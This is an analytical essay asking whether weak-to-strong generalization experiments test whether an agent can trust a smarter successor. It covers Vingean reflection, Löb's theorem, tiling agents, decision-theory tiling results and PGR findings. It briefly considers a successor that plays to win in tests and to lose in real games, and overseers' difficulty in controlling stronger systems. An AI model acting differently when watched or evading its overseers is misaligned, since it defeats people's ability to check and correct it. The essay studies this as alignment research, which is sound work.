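# Do weak-to-strong generalization experiments test whether an agent can trust a smarter successor?

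## The trust problem and the experiment compared with it

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Its programmers could not have predicted its moves, yet they had good reasons to run it. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them, call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection. An agent does it when considering whether to trust a system, often a smarter successor, whose exact actions the agent cannot predict. In December 2023 researchers at OpenAI published experiments on what looks like a related problem. They trained strong language models on answers from weaker models and measured how far the strong models surpassed the weak ones. They did not present this work as a test of Vingean reflection, so any argument for treating it as one has to start with what each involves.

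### What Deep Blue's programmers knew

Deep Blue's programmers had trouble explaining or predicting its moves. Horgan interviewed them in 1996 for *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, three weeks after an earlier version of the machine had lost to Kasparov by four games to two. Murray Campbell, the best chess player on the team, said that even a move already made was hard to explain, because the machine had searched about 20 billion positions to choose it. The machine printed only the main line of that search. Feng-hsiung Hsu said that the same program on the same hardware might behave differently if given the same position twice, because many processors searched in parallel. Joseph Hoane, one of the programmers, said that any cheap commercial chess program could beat him.

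Deep Blue's makers did know how it chose its moves. It searched the tree of possible moves and replies, usually to a depth of six to eight pairs of moves, and put a value on the positions it reached. Campbell explained in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* that the main processors did part of the computation, passed the more complex parts to special chips, and used the values that came back to choose a move. Someone who knows that higher values mean better prospects for the machine's side, and that the machine plays towards the best value, knows what each move is for without knowing which move it will be. *Vingean reflection*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes the makers as having a well-founded but abstract belief, based on how the program searched, that it was "trying to win" and would reason effectively to that end.

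The entry leaves out how much testing accompanied this reasoning. According to *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997), a report in the New York Times, the team discovered three months before the second match that the machine was registering a queen on squares where there was none. A newly designed chip was at fault, and the repair took two weeks. Until then the argument from the search still held as far as it went, since the machine did look for the best-valued move, but it was evaluating the wrong position. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin spent months playing positions against the machine to find weaknesses. He noticed, for instance, that it exchanged pawns too early whenever the exchange would open a file for a rook, and Hoane's job was to turn such observations into code. After all this Campbell was confident that the 1997 machine was much better than the 1996 one, but he told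 Scientific American that even going into the last game he had thought a drawn match the most likely outcome. The team was therefore more confident about what the machine was searching for than about the result.

### Vinge's principle and Vingean reflection

Deep Blue's programmers could not have predicted all its moves, however hard they worked. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains why. Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move in every position could make the same moves and play at least as well. A person who plays worse than the machine therefore cannot know all its moves, and whoever writes a program that plays better than any human gives up the ability to predict all its moves.

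The argument holds only if the domain is too complicated for perfect play and the person predicts without a machine's help. Commenting under the entry, a reader questions the second condition by asking whether a person could do all of Deep Blue's computations on paper. In principle a person could, but at one position a second, searching 20 billion positions would take more than six hundred years. The argument is therefore about what an agent can work out in the time it has.

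An agent that cannot predict every move of a stronger player may still predict most of them. Frederick Friedel, Kasparov's computer adviser, told the New York Times that Fritz, a chess program a thousand times less powerful than Deep Blue, had reproduced 80 percent of Deep Blue's moves in the match within a minute or so of analysis. Most of the others took Fritz six to eight hours. It never found perhaps 1 percent of the moves, even after Friedel and Kasparov gave it substantial clues. If Friedel's figures are right, Fritz could foresee all but a handful of Deep Blue's moves.

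Vinge's principle, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is that an agent building a smarter agent must usually approve the smarter agent's design without knowing its exact future actions. Vingean reflection is the reasoning that would let it do so responsibly. MIRI's *New report*, which introduces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that this reasoning has to be abstract because a self-improving agent that could predict its successors' actions in detail would already be as smart as they are. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) draws a criterion from the same idea. An agent should be able to trust its future self to apply its intelligence to the agent's goals, without being able to predict precisely what that future self will do.

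People meet this criterion all the time. A driver heading to a new city plans the route but not each step, and trusts their later self with the rest. Arbital describes a case with no second agent, in which a chess program that can model its own reasoning must decide whether to think for another minute. The program cannot predict what its further thoughts will be, but it would have no reason to continue if it expected them to aim at losing.

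An AI system that designs its replacement, or rewrites its own code, is in the same position as Deep Blue's programmers. It has to judge in advance a long series of actions by its successor, few of which it could have worked out itself. The standard theory of rational choice is little help because it assumes an agent that knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. For such an agent, *Embedded Agency* points out, knowing that its future self will act rationally amounts to knowing what that self will do. Researchers have therefore looked for other accounts of trust. They first tried to base trust on formal proof, but a theorem by the logician Martin Löb is an obstacle to this approach.

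The chess case is also easier than the general one because the rules of chess define winning and any spectator can check who won. *Embedded Agency* treats three situations as versions of one problem: a human building an AI system, an agent relying on its future self, and an AI system building a successor more intelligent than itself. In all three, the predecessor may be unable to specify its goals exactly, which makes it hard to guarantee that the successor will serve them. The successor will also have to act in situations that the predecessor does not understand.

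### A weak-to-strong experiment

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments that start with pretrained language models, which have learned to predict the text of a very large collection. Fine-tuning is a shorter phase of training that adapts such a model to a particular task using labelled examples. A label is the answer that the training treats as right, such as "correct" or "incorrect" for a proposed answer to a science question. The ground truth is the set of answers that really are right. The experimenters fine-tune a small model, the teacher, on ground truth. The teacher then labels new examples, making some mistakes, and the experimenters fine-tune a much larger model, the student, on those labels while withholding the ground truth. Finally, they score both models against the ground truth on a test. If the student does better than the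 teacher, Burns and colleagues call the result weak-to-strong generalization.

They ran this procedure on standard language tasks, on chess puzzles in which the student has to find the best first move, and on reward modeling, a task from OpenAI's own production of ChatGPT. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train assistants, people compare several replies to the same request and mark which they prefer. A separate reward model learns to predict these preferences, and the developers then train the assistant to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Burns and colleagues measure how accurately the reward model predicts the human preferences but do not use it to train an assistant.

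### Whom the small model stands for

Reinforcement learning from human feedback works as long as people can tell good behaviour from bad, and OpenAI's researchers expected that people would be unable to do this for superhuman models. In an example from Burns and colleagues, a superhuman assistant writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, and human evaluators cannot reliably tell whether the code does what the user asked or is safe to run. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), calls humans "weak supervisors" of such models and asks how weak supervisors can "trust and control" much stronger systems.

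Superhuman models did not exist in 2023, so the researchers used a small model in place of the human and a large model in place of the superhuman system. A drawing in the announcement shows three situations side by side: a human supervising a weaker AI system, a human supervising a smarter one, and a small model supervising a large one. In this analogy, the small model represents a person, not an AI system that designs and approves a successor.

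OpenAI's wider plan, which Burns and colleagues sketch in an appendix, does involve successors. The company would first align a model capable enough to do alignment research, with weak-to-strong training as one of several possible methods. Staff would check the result with other tools, such as deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. The model would then do the research needed to align vastly smarter systems, and the process would continue from there. OpenAI intended weak-to-strong training for the first model in this series. Later, AI systems would help make their successors, which is much closer to the situation that Vingean reflection describes.

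### Why the comparison suggests itself

In their survey of earlier research, Burns and colleagues cite *Embedded Agency* among the works that had directly addressed the core challenge of aligning superhuman models, though mostly through theoretical frameworks and toy problems. They wanted a setup that kept that challenge and also allowed experiments. The citation concerns the challenge in general, and reading it as a claim about Vingean reflection in particular would go too far.

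The better reason for comparing the two problems is that in both, a weaker party must rely on a stronger one whose answers it cannot reproduce. The chess argument carries over with small changes. A teacher that could give every answer its student gives would score as well as the student, so whenever the student scores higher, it must have given some answers that the teacher would not have given. This at least resembles the situation of Deep Blue's programmers, who could not match its moves.

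Weak-to-strong experiments also have a practical appeal, because formal work on Vingean reflection has advanced slowly. *Embedded Agency* acknowledges that the formal results so far cover only limited sorts of decision procedure. A weak-to-strong experiment needs only two models and a task with known answers, and it produces a number. If that number measured how far a predecessor can trust a smarter successor, researchers could settle by experiment part of a problem they have so far approached mainly through logic.

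The comparison raises two questions, the first of which is whether the experiment does measure this. Deep Blue's programmers decided to trust the machine before it played, and they could explain why by describing how it searched and how it had done in tests. To find the same kind of trust in a weak-to-strong experiment, we have to say who in the experiment decides anything about the student, and on what grounds. We also have to ask whether a high score on questions with known answers is evidence of what the student would try to do elsewhere.

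The second question is whether trust can extend over repeated steps. A self-improving system would build a successor, which would build another, and so on. OpenAI's plan likewise involves a series of increasingly capable systems. The basic experiment has one teacher and one student. Even if a good score justified trust across that single step, the first agent in a long chain would need to know whether the justification still holds when the student becomes the next teacher, and at each later step, with systems that the first agent could never have examined.

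## Trusting a successor by proof or by expectation

Researchers have formally defined trust in a successor in two main ways. In the older version, an agent trusts a successor if it can prove that whatever the successor does will achieve the goal. In the newer version, an agent trusts a successor if it expects to gain nothing by changing the successor. The work began with proof even though, according to MIRI, Fallenstein and Soares doubted that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on proofs. They considered formal proof the best model of abstract reasoning then available, and hoped its lessons would carry over to more realistic agents.

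### Acting only on proof

The basic setting comes from a 2013 draft by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent has a goal, G, and a formal theory, T, which consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. T includes at least ordinary arithmetic. The agent may take an action only after it has found a proof in T that the action achieves G. (A proof that the action changes nothing of importance will also do.)

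Building another agent is one of the actions open to it. Suppose that a parent is considering a child that uses the same theory T and obeys the same rule. The parent can study the child's design and verify, for instance, that the child's motors move only after a proof checker has accepted a proof. By Vinge's principle it cannot list the child's future actions and check them one at a time. It can speak of them only inside quantifiers, which are phrases such as "for every action". To approve the child it would have to reason like this:

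1. For every action b, if the child takes b, then T proves that b achieves G.
2. For every action b, if T proves that b achieves G, then b achieves G.
3. Therefore every action the child takes achieves G.

Line 1 follows from the child's design. The parent may act on line 2 only after proving it in T. If T is consistent, no such proof exists, even though the parent relies on T for everything it does and line 2 therefore looks harmless.

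### Löb's theorem

Arithmetic can express statements about proofs because a proof is a finite string of symbols, which a number can encode. The arithmetical statement that T proves φ is written □φ. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T can prove "□φ → φ" (if T proves φ, then φ) only if T also proves φ itself. For example, if T proved "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it would also prove 0 = 1 and so be inconsistent. The quoted statement amounts to saying that T is consistent, so this case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

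The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence L, which is equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ", or □L → φ. It also uses three standard facts about provability. Whenever T proves a sentence, T also proves that it proves that sentence. T can prove this fact about itself. T can also prove that if it proves an implication and its premise, it proves the conclusion.

1. T proves □L → □(□L → φ), because L implies □L → φ.
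2. So T proves □L → (□□L → □φ), because provability carries over from the premise of an implication to its conclusion.
3. T proves □L → □□L.
4. From 2 and 3, T proves □L → □φ.
5. Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Then T proves □L → φ.
6. But □L → φ is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
7. Since T proves L, it also proves □L, and by line 5 it proves φ.

Line 2 of the parent's reasoning covers every action. If T proved it, T would prove each of its instances. By Löb's theorem, for every action, T would then prove that the action achieves G, so an agent using T could justify even actions that would ruin the goal. This is the Löbian obstacle. The parent could avoid it for any single action by proving that the action achieves G without relying on the child's proof, but it would have to know which action the child was going to take.

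The obstacle remains even without the unlimited computing power that logicians usually assume. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) introduces a version of the theorem for systems with limited memory and processing speed. Critch applies it to agents that write proofs about themselves and one another, and in that setting the theorem helps the agents cooperate.

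A change in the rule of action can make matters worse. Suppose an action passes the test if it achieves G, or if T proves that it passes the test. This rule is meant to let a parent accept its child's proofs while ensuring that any chain of proofs ends in an action that achieves G, but it doesn't ensure this. Under this rule, if T proves that an action passes, then it passes, and T can prove this implication for any action. By Löb's theorem, T then proves that every action passes, so the agent can do anything and still prove that it followed its rule.

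### Successors with weaker theories

A parent can get past the obstacle if its theory is stronger than its child's. Let T+1 be T plus the principle that whatever T proves is true. A parent that uses T+1 can approve a child that uses T, because it has line 2 as an axiom. The child has only T, so it can approve only agents that use a weaker theory. A founder that uses T+10 can have ten generations of successors that pass the test, the last of which uses plain T.

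A line of successors still ends if it starts from an infinitely strong theory. Logicians extend the series to a theory T+ω that contains T+1, T+2 and all the rest. But a parent using T+ω must give its child some particular theory T+n, and the line then has n steps left. Lines that start from even higher theories also end, because these theories correspond to ordinals, the numbers that extend counting into the infinite, and every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

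Each successor also loses some mathematical ability. The hydra game is a well-known example. A hydra is a branching tree whose tips are heads. The player cuts off one head at a time, and the hydra grows new copies of part of what is left. However badly the player chooses, the hydra eventually dies. Ordinary arithmetic can prove this for hydras of any one height, but not for all heights at once. The general proof becomes possible if we add the principle that whatever arithmetic proves is true. A parent with this stronger theory could therefore justify an action that depended on the general result, but the child it had approved could not. A self-improving agent's successors might be faster and better informed, but each would be able to justify less than the one before.

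The agent could treat building successors differently from its other actions. It would need to prove that its other actions achieve G, but to build a child it would need to prove only that the child will follow the same rule. It would not need line 2, because it would never have to conclude that the child's actions achieve G. This avoids the obstacle only if there is a clear boundary between the agent's own workings and the rest of the world. In practice the boundary is easy to cross. An agent forbidden to change part of its code from within could build a machine that changes it from outside, and even attaching a new processor is hard to classify as internal or external.

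A less ambitious way to use proof is to keep the proof checker fixed. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that each change a program makes to itself should carry a proof. Amin argues that progress in verification and in large language models makes it worth revisiting programs that inspect and change themselves, which have resisted this kind of analysis. If people outside the system already trust the checker, the program need not prove that its own logic is sound. The obstacle returns if the system may also replace the checker.

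### Two repairs and what they cost

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted a parent to approve a child as strong as itself, and found two ways to do it. One uses an endless sequence of theories, T0, T1, T2 and so on, each of which includes all of T and has the principle that whatever the next theory proves is true. In this simple form it fails, because T0 can turn any of its own proofs into a proof in T1 by raising all the indices by one. T0 can then derive that its own proofs are sound, which makes it inconsistent.

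They therefore attached a condition to each principle. The first principle became that whatever T1 proves is true, provided that the number 0 does not encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory. The second became that whatever T2 proves is true, provided that the number 1 does not, and so on. T0 can verify the condition for any given number, so a parent can always approve the next child. T0 cannot prove the condition for all numbers at once, because that would prove set theory consistent, so it can no longer raise all the indices at once. The construction works, but T0 now proves that some number does encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory. An agent that reasoned this way could trust its successors only by believing something that nearly all mathematicians think is false.

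*Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, an online overview of the research, calls this repair Marcello's Waterfall and describes a second defect, the procrastination paradox. Suppose the goal is that somebody presses a button at some time. The agent can prove that its successor will ensure this happens, so leaving the job to the successor counts as achieving the goal. The successor can prove the same about its own successor, and nobody ever presses the button.

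One answer is that the paradox arises only when delay makes the outcome no worse by the agent's own goal. An agent that preferred the button to be pressed sooner would press it now. This answer covers many goals, but perhaps not all. Someone who wants civilization to last indefinitely may think that no finite period, however long, would be almost as good, and discounting the future would misrepresent what that person wants.

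The other repair, parametric polymorphism, adds a symbol k for a whole number about which the theory specifies almost nothing. It also adds the principle that if k is greater than zero, whatever the theory proves is true once k − 1 replaces k. When a child proves that an action is safe for k steps, the parent may conclude that it is safe for k − 1. Viewed from outside the theory, k can stand for any number, however large, without making the theory inconsistent, so the line of successors can be as long as one likes. According to the overview, this method also avoids the procrastination paradox, as does a modified waterfall. It is unclear what k would be for an actual agent, or what it would mean for the agent to believe it has k steps left when it cannot find out k's value.

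The repairs show that Löb's theorem does not rule out every formal system in which a parent approves a child of equal strength. But they do this by giving the parent either a strange belief or a strange quantity, and neither looks like a good reason to trust the child.

### Trust as having no wish to modify

In everyday life, people trust others on expectation rather than proof. They let a surgeon operate because they expect a better result than they would get by interfering. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds a theory on such expectations. It starts from Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Armstrong did not show that probabilistic agents would trust their successors, and Demski and colleagues look for conditions under which they would. Demski has since written that he has lost interest in the Löbian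 approach. He thinks maximizing expected value describes an agent better than proving every action safe.

In their definition, a trustor trusts a trustee if it does not prefer to modify the trustee when it has the chance. Trust is always relative to a set of possible modifications. A set of properties tiles if an agent with those properties, at every moment, trusts its later selves with respect to modifications that could remove those properties. The name comes from tiles that repeat across a floor. Arbital calls an agent "reflectively stable" if it thinks the way it wants to think.

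A desirable property seldom tiles by itself. Suppose an AI system avoids harming people. To argue that it will keep this property, we have to appeal to other facts about it, such as how it makes decisions. If the system would change those, the argument doesn't apply to its later versions. Demski and colleagues therefore study whole agent designs.

The trustor and trustee can also be different kinds of agent. If the trustor is a human and the trustee is an AI system, the question is when people can justifiably trust the system's decisions. The paper describes this case as perhaps even more important than the one with two AI systems. If the roles are reversed, trust would mean that the AI system is content to let people make their own choices, including the choice to switch it off.

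### Three tiling theorems

Some standard theories of rational choice fail to tile. An agent that follows one may want to commit to carrying out a costly threat, since a credible threat might never have to be carried out. But once the threat has failed to deter, carrying it out is pointless, and the agent will not do it. The agent would therefore have liked to modify itself beforehand so that it would follow through. An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned which situation it was in, so it should not need commitments.

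The usual example is counterfactual mugging. A being that predicts the agent perfectly tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay expects to gain $45, which is half of $100 minus half of $10. After heads, paying only loses $10, and an agent following most decision theories would refuse. An agent that expected to refuse would want to change itself before the toss. A UDT agent has no reason to change itself because it already pays.

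UDT 1.1, one of two versions Dai proposed, selects an entire policy at once. A policy lists an action for every observation the agent might make, and the agent adopts the one with the highest expected utility by its prior beliefs. Demski and colleagues prove that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification. Their only assumption is Policy Fairness, which means that the value of a policy depends only on the outward behaviour it leads to. The theorem needs some such assumption because an environment could otherwise penalize agents merely for leaving themselves unmodified.

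The proof pairs every policy that involves self-modification with one that produces the same behaviour without it. For example, instead of rewiring its circuits, a robot could pretend to do so and then act as the rewired robot would have. By Policy Fairness, the two policies have the same value, so the self-modifying one cannot be strictly better.

Demski and colleagues call this result "not very satisfying". One enormous calculation fixes every action in advance, leaving the agent no later decision to trust. The agent satisfies the theorem by doing something it generally cannot do, according to Vinge's principle. No powerful agent could work this way, since it would have to do all its thinking before its first observation.

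UDT 1.0 looks more realistic because it chooses one action at a time, for the observation it has just made, while uncertain how it will act on other observations. But that uncertainty creates a different difficulty. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button on two occasions, and its memory of the first is erased before the second. It receives $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it probably presses red on the other occasion, it will press red on this one, and if it does so both times it gets $5 instead of $10. This possibility gives the agent a reason to modify itself to be more like UDT 1.1.

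To exclude such cases, the authors assume Policy Coordination, which says that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual one, the agent also judges each of that policy's actions to be at least as good as the action it actually takes. From this and Policy Fairness, they prove that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. They are rightly dissatisfied with this theorem either way, because the agent trusts itself only by the assumption that it considers its own decisions good, and how it makes those decisions contributes nothing to the conclusion.

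The third theorem comes closest to Vingean reflection. The agent knows that it will always take the action UDT 1.0 selects, but not which action that is. Demski and colleagues assume that any self-modification changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation and cannot force further modifications. They also replace Policy Fairness with a more detailed version, under which forcing a later action is worth the same as behaving the same way outwardly without self-modifying and taking the later action anyway.

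The argument then runs as follows. Suppose the agent considers forcing itself to do some particular thing on a later occasion.

1. Forcing that action is worth no more than forcing the best action available on that occasion.
2. Forcing the best action is worth no more than leaving the choice to a process that looks for the best action. This step is an assumption, which the authors call Faith in Joint Argmax ("argmax" is the mathematical term for the option with the highest value).
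3. The search in step 2 considers the present and later actions together, while UDT 1.0 will consider the later one separately. A further assumption, Action Coordination, is that the agent is certain both would select the same later action.
4. The agent knows that it will in fact use UDT 1.0 on the later occasion. It therefore gains nothing by forcing the action.

Deep Blue's programmers reasoned in the same way, from how a choice is made to how good it will be. The paper accepts this as a Vingean result but lists several weaknesses. The limits on self-modification are severe. The paper suggests they can be relaxed, though not completely, because an agent that learns from experience can never observe all the consequences of a permanent change to itself. The second step also makes a very strong assumption, that the agent knows, or overestimates, the exact value of a choice it has not yet made.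 The paper compares this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and calls it "almost a violation" of Vinge's principle.

A weaker assumption may be enough. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned draft, allows the agent to misjudge the value of its future choice by up to some amount, and the conclusion weakens by the same amount. If the agent can be wrong by 0.01, it might prefer a self-modification, but by no more than 0.01. This follows directly from the original proof. The draft also claims that the average error shrinks to zero as the agent learns, but this depends on further conditions, such as the agent exploring its environment or its options having a convenient structure. That claim is worth pursuing but is not yet an established theorem.

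### Beliefs about later beliefs

The third theorem also requires an agent to have expectations about its own expectations, which ordinary probability theory has no ready way to represent. Jessica Taylor, Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein developed one possible tool, the reflective oracle. This is an imaginary device that answers questions about what any program will output, including programs that consult the oracle. With it, agents can hold consistent beliefs about agents like themselves. Demski objects that the oracle makes trust too easy, because an agent that has one can foresee everything its successor will do. That foresight removes the part of the problem that made it Vingean, and no known physical process could provide it.

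Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in a 2016 paper of that name, makes no such assumption. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes more. The traditional test of rational belief is that nobody can offer a person a set of bets that is certain to lose them money. Demski and colleagues point out that this test assumes a bookmaker who has worked out every consequence of the person's beliefs. Logical induction requires only that no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits from the inductor's probabilities while risking a limited amount.

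Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor comes to trust its later self. Suppose the inductor has not yet settled a statement, such as one about a distant digit of π. Conditional on its giving the statement a probability above 0.8 after more computation, its present probability for the statement is at least about 0.8. This inequality becomes reliable only as the inductor runs for longer. Löb's theorem prevents a consistent proof-based agent from accepting, in general, that what it will later prove is true. A logical inductor, however, can accept that what it will later consider probable is probable, even without knowing what it will conclude.

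This result concerns beliefs, but an agent also has to act. A UDT agent acts on what it would have wanted at the beginning, and a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, so a logical inductor is a poor starting point for UDT. Demski and Martín Soto worked on extra conditions that would combine the two, but they produced a version of UDT that Demski and colleagues describe as not very good, and they did not get a tiling theorem. The original result also applies only to a single reasoner that keeps running, so it does not cover a successor with a different design.

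### Total trust and a chess engine

Philosophers have studied the more general question of when to defer to someone else's opinion. Kevin Dorst and colleagues, in *Deference Done Better* (2021), propose a criterion called total trust. You totally trust an expert if, for every quantity X and threshold t, your expectation of X is at least t given that the expert's is at least t. In symbols, E(X | Eₑ(X) ≥ t) ≥ t, where E is your expectation and Eₑ the expert's. For example, if you learn that a forecaster expects at least 10 millimetres of rain tomorrow, you should expect at least 10 millimetres too. The criterion also applies to −X, since X can be any quantity, so when the expert's expectation of X is at most t, yours is too.

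You can satisfy this criterion without knowing what the expert thinks, as long as you know how your own opinion would respond if you found out. Dorst and colleagues prove that total trust is equivalent to preferring to base any decision on the expert's opinions instead of your own.

Suppose a chess player has three reasonable moves, A, B and C, and must either play one herself or let an engine choose. She thinks A wins with probability 0.55, B with 0.41 and C with 0.29. She can't tell which move the engine will pick, but she knows it is much stronger than she is, so she would raise her estimate for whichever move it picked.

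| Move | Her probability that it wins | Her probability that the engine picks it | Her probability that it wins if the engine picks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| B | 0.41 | 0.3 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.29 | 0.2 | 0.85 |

If she lets the engine choose, her probability of winning is 0.5 × 0.92 + 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.85, which is 0.90. No move she could name in advance gives her more than 0.55. These figures are consistent because her probability of winning with A depends on whether the engine picks it. That probability is 0.92 if the engine picks A and 0.18 if it doesn't, and she considers the two equally likely, so it averages 0.55.

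Under Demski and colleagues' definition, she trusts the engine with respect to one modification, replacing its move with hers. She would accept a better engine that won with probability 0.95, so she does not trust the first engine with respect to being replaced.

She also doesn't need to totally trust the engine. Suppose it is overconfident and always gives the move it picks a 0.99 chance of winning, while she still expects that move to win with probability 0.9. Total trust then fails at the threshold of 0.99. The overconfidence does no harm as long as the only decision is who picks the move. But if the players can end the game in exchange for a prize worth 0.95 of a win, playing on is the better choice by the engine's estimate, and she would do better to take the prize. Total trust rules out such cases because it has to hold for every decision.

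Total trust also covers only what the expert believes. The person who defers still decides how to act on those beliefs, but a successor acts for itself. An engine built to lose might evaluate every position accurately and use those evaluations to find the worst move. The player could then rightly accept all its estimates and still refuse to let it play. Her figure of 0.9 depends on her beliefs about the engine's goal and about how well it calculates, and she needs evidence for both.

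### Conditions for an experimental test

None of this work describes an experiment on trained models, but it suggests what one would have to include for its result to count as evidence about Vingean reflection. The four conditions below are inferred from the theory and do not appear as a list in any of this work.

The predecessor must be unable to predict the successor's actions. If the parent knew which action its child would take, it could look for its own proof and the Löbian obstacle would not arise. Reflective oracles and the first theorem about UDT fail as solutions for the same reason. The predecessor can still consider some actions more likely than others. The chess player gives the engine's possible choices probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and could have given one of them 0.8. But in some cases that matter, she must be unable to work out the engine's choice in the time she has,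 so that she has to trust it for some reason other than foresight.

The predecessor also has to make the judgment itself. In the older theory the proof is in the parent's own system, and in the newer theory the expectation is the trustor's own. An outsider may know much more. A mathematician who is sure that T is sound can see that a child using T will never act on a false proof. The parent cannot prove this, and that inability is the Löbian obstacle. An experimenter with an answer key is in the mathematician's position, and may find that a successor performs very well without learning whether the predecessor had any good reason to expect it.

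Trusting a successor means trusting its aims and its way of reasoning. Someone who checks each answer and accepts the good ones does not need to trust whoever produced them. In the proof-based version, the parent approves a rule that governs all the child's actions, and in the third UDT theorem, the agent knows only the procedure that will select its action. A record of good answers can still be relevant, as the engine's past games are to the chess player, but the predecessor also needs a reason to think the same aims and reasoning will operate in situations the record does not cover. The engine built to lose shows why accuracy is not enough. An engine that plays to win in practice games and to lose in tournaments would have a perfect record until its first tournament.

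Finally, the trust has to be repeatable. The successor must be able to approve its own successor on the same kind of grounds, and the first agent must have reason to expect that it will do so responsibly. Testing this requires several generations and some measure of what is lost in each handover. One successful handover is not enough, because it can occur in a line that is bound to end. For example, an agent using T+10 is fully justified in approving a child that uses T+9, but that step alone does not show that the line has only nine generations left.

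## How weak-to-strong experiments work and what they found

In each experiment, Burns and colleagues also trained a second copy of the student on correct answers. They used it only for comparison, to show how well the student could have done with better labels.

### Three training runs and one number

For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues split each dataset in half, keeping examples that shared a question in the same half. The teacher trained on the first half and labelled the second half for the student, giving each example a probability, such as 0.7 for "correct", instead of a simple "correct" or "incorrect". For the third run, they trained the original pretrained version of the larger model on ground truth. They call its score the strong ceiling performance and treat it as the model's performance when all its knowledge is applied to the task.

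The performance gap recovered (PGR) combines the three scores:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the teacher scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%. The student has gained 12 of the 20 points between its teacher and the ceiling, so the PGR is 0.6, or 60%. The PGR would be 0 if the student only matched its teacher, negative if it did worse, and 1 if it reached the ceiling. It can exceed 1 because the ceiling is the result of one training run, not a limit on what the model can do.

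PGR becomes erratic when the teacher is already close to the ceiling. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) report a case in which the teacher judged the sentiment of Amazon reviews with 69.7% accuracy and the ceiling was 71.3%. One training method produced a student with 66.3% accuracy, about three and a half points below its teacher, for a PGR of −218%.

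Computing PGR requires an answer key, both to train the ceiling model and to score all three models. The teacher has no key for the examples it labels, so it could not compute PGR itself. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that no key would exist for tasks that people cannot evaluate. They also used their answer key many times while developing their methods, though they kept their largest model and about half of the language datasets out of that process.

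### The models and the tasks

All the models in the main experiments belonged to the GPT-4 family. They shared an architecture and a pretraining dataset, but the amount of computation used to pretrain them varied by seven orders of magnitude. A "GPT-2-level" teacher is a small member of this family, not OpenAI's older GPT-2 model.

The language tasks came from 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense, sentiment and whether one sentence follows from another. Burns and colleagues turned each dataset into yes-or-no questions. For example, they split a multiple-choice question into several pairs, each made up of the question and one proposed answer. They kept equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so guessing would score 50%.

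In the chess task, the model read the moves of a game up to the puzzle position and had to write the best next move. The teacher trained on 50,000 puzzles, the student trained on another 50,000 that the teacher had labelled, and the test used 5,000 more. The models had already seen chess in pretraining, in games between players rated 1800 or higher, who did not always make the best move. For reward modelling, the researchers used OpenAI's data for training ChatGPT's reward models. The teacher learned from half of the human comparisons and then labelled the other half with its own preferences.

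### What plain training recovered

In the simplest version, which Burns and colleagues call naive fine-tuning, the student trains only to match the teacher's labels. The student still outperformed its teacher in almost every pairing of models, though the margin varied widely.

The language results were the most encouraging, with students recovering more than 20% of the gap even when the teacher was far smaller, and the largest students often recovering more than half. PGR rose with both teacher size and student size.

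In chess, PGR could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest teachers. For any one teacher, it fell as the student grew. Going through models of intermediate size worked better than one large step. If the gap between people and future AI systems is more like the gap in chess, the language results are a poor guide to it.

Results were worst on reward modelling, where students usually recovered about 10% of the performance gap and almost never more than 20%, even when their teachers were not much smaller than they were. Because developers use reward modelling to align assistants, Burns and colleagues concluded that current methods would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

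Before training the student on preferences, the researchers trained it to predict the text of the conversations and replies, without labels showing which replies people had preferred. This generative fine-tuning raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points, measured against a ceiling model that had gone through the same step. Some of the replies came from people or from stronger models, so the text may have given the student some help that a weak teacher could not provide.

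PGR reached about 30 to 40% when training was also stopped at the point where the student scored best on ground truth. This was a demonstration, not a usable method, because finding that point requires the correct answers. Stopping early helped because students with much weaker teachers tended to improve at first and then get worse as they learned the teacher's errors, often before they had seen every example once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point raised PGR by about 15 percentage points over training to the end.

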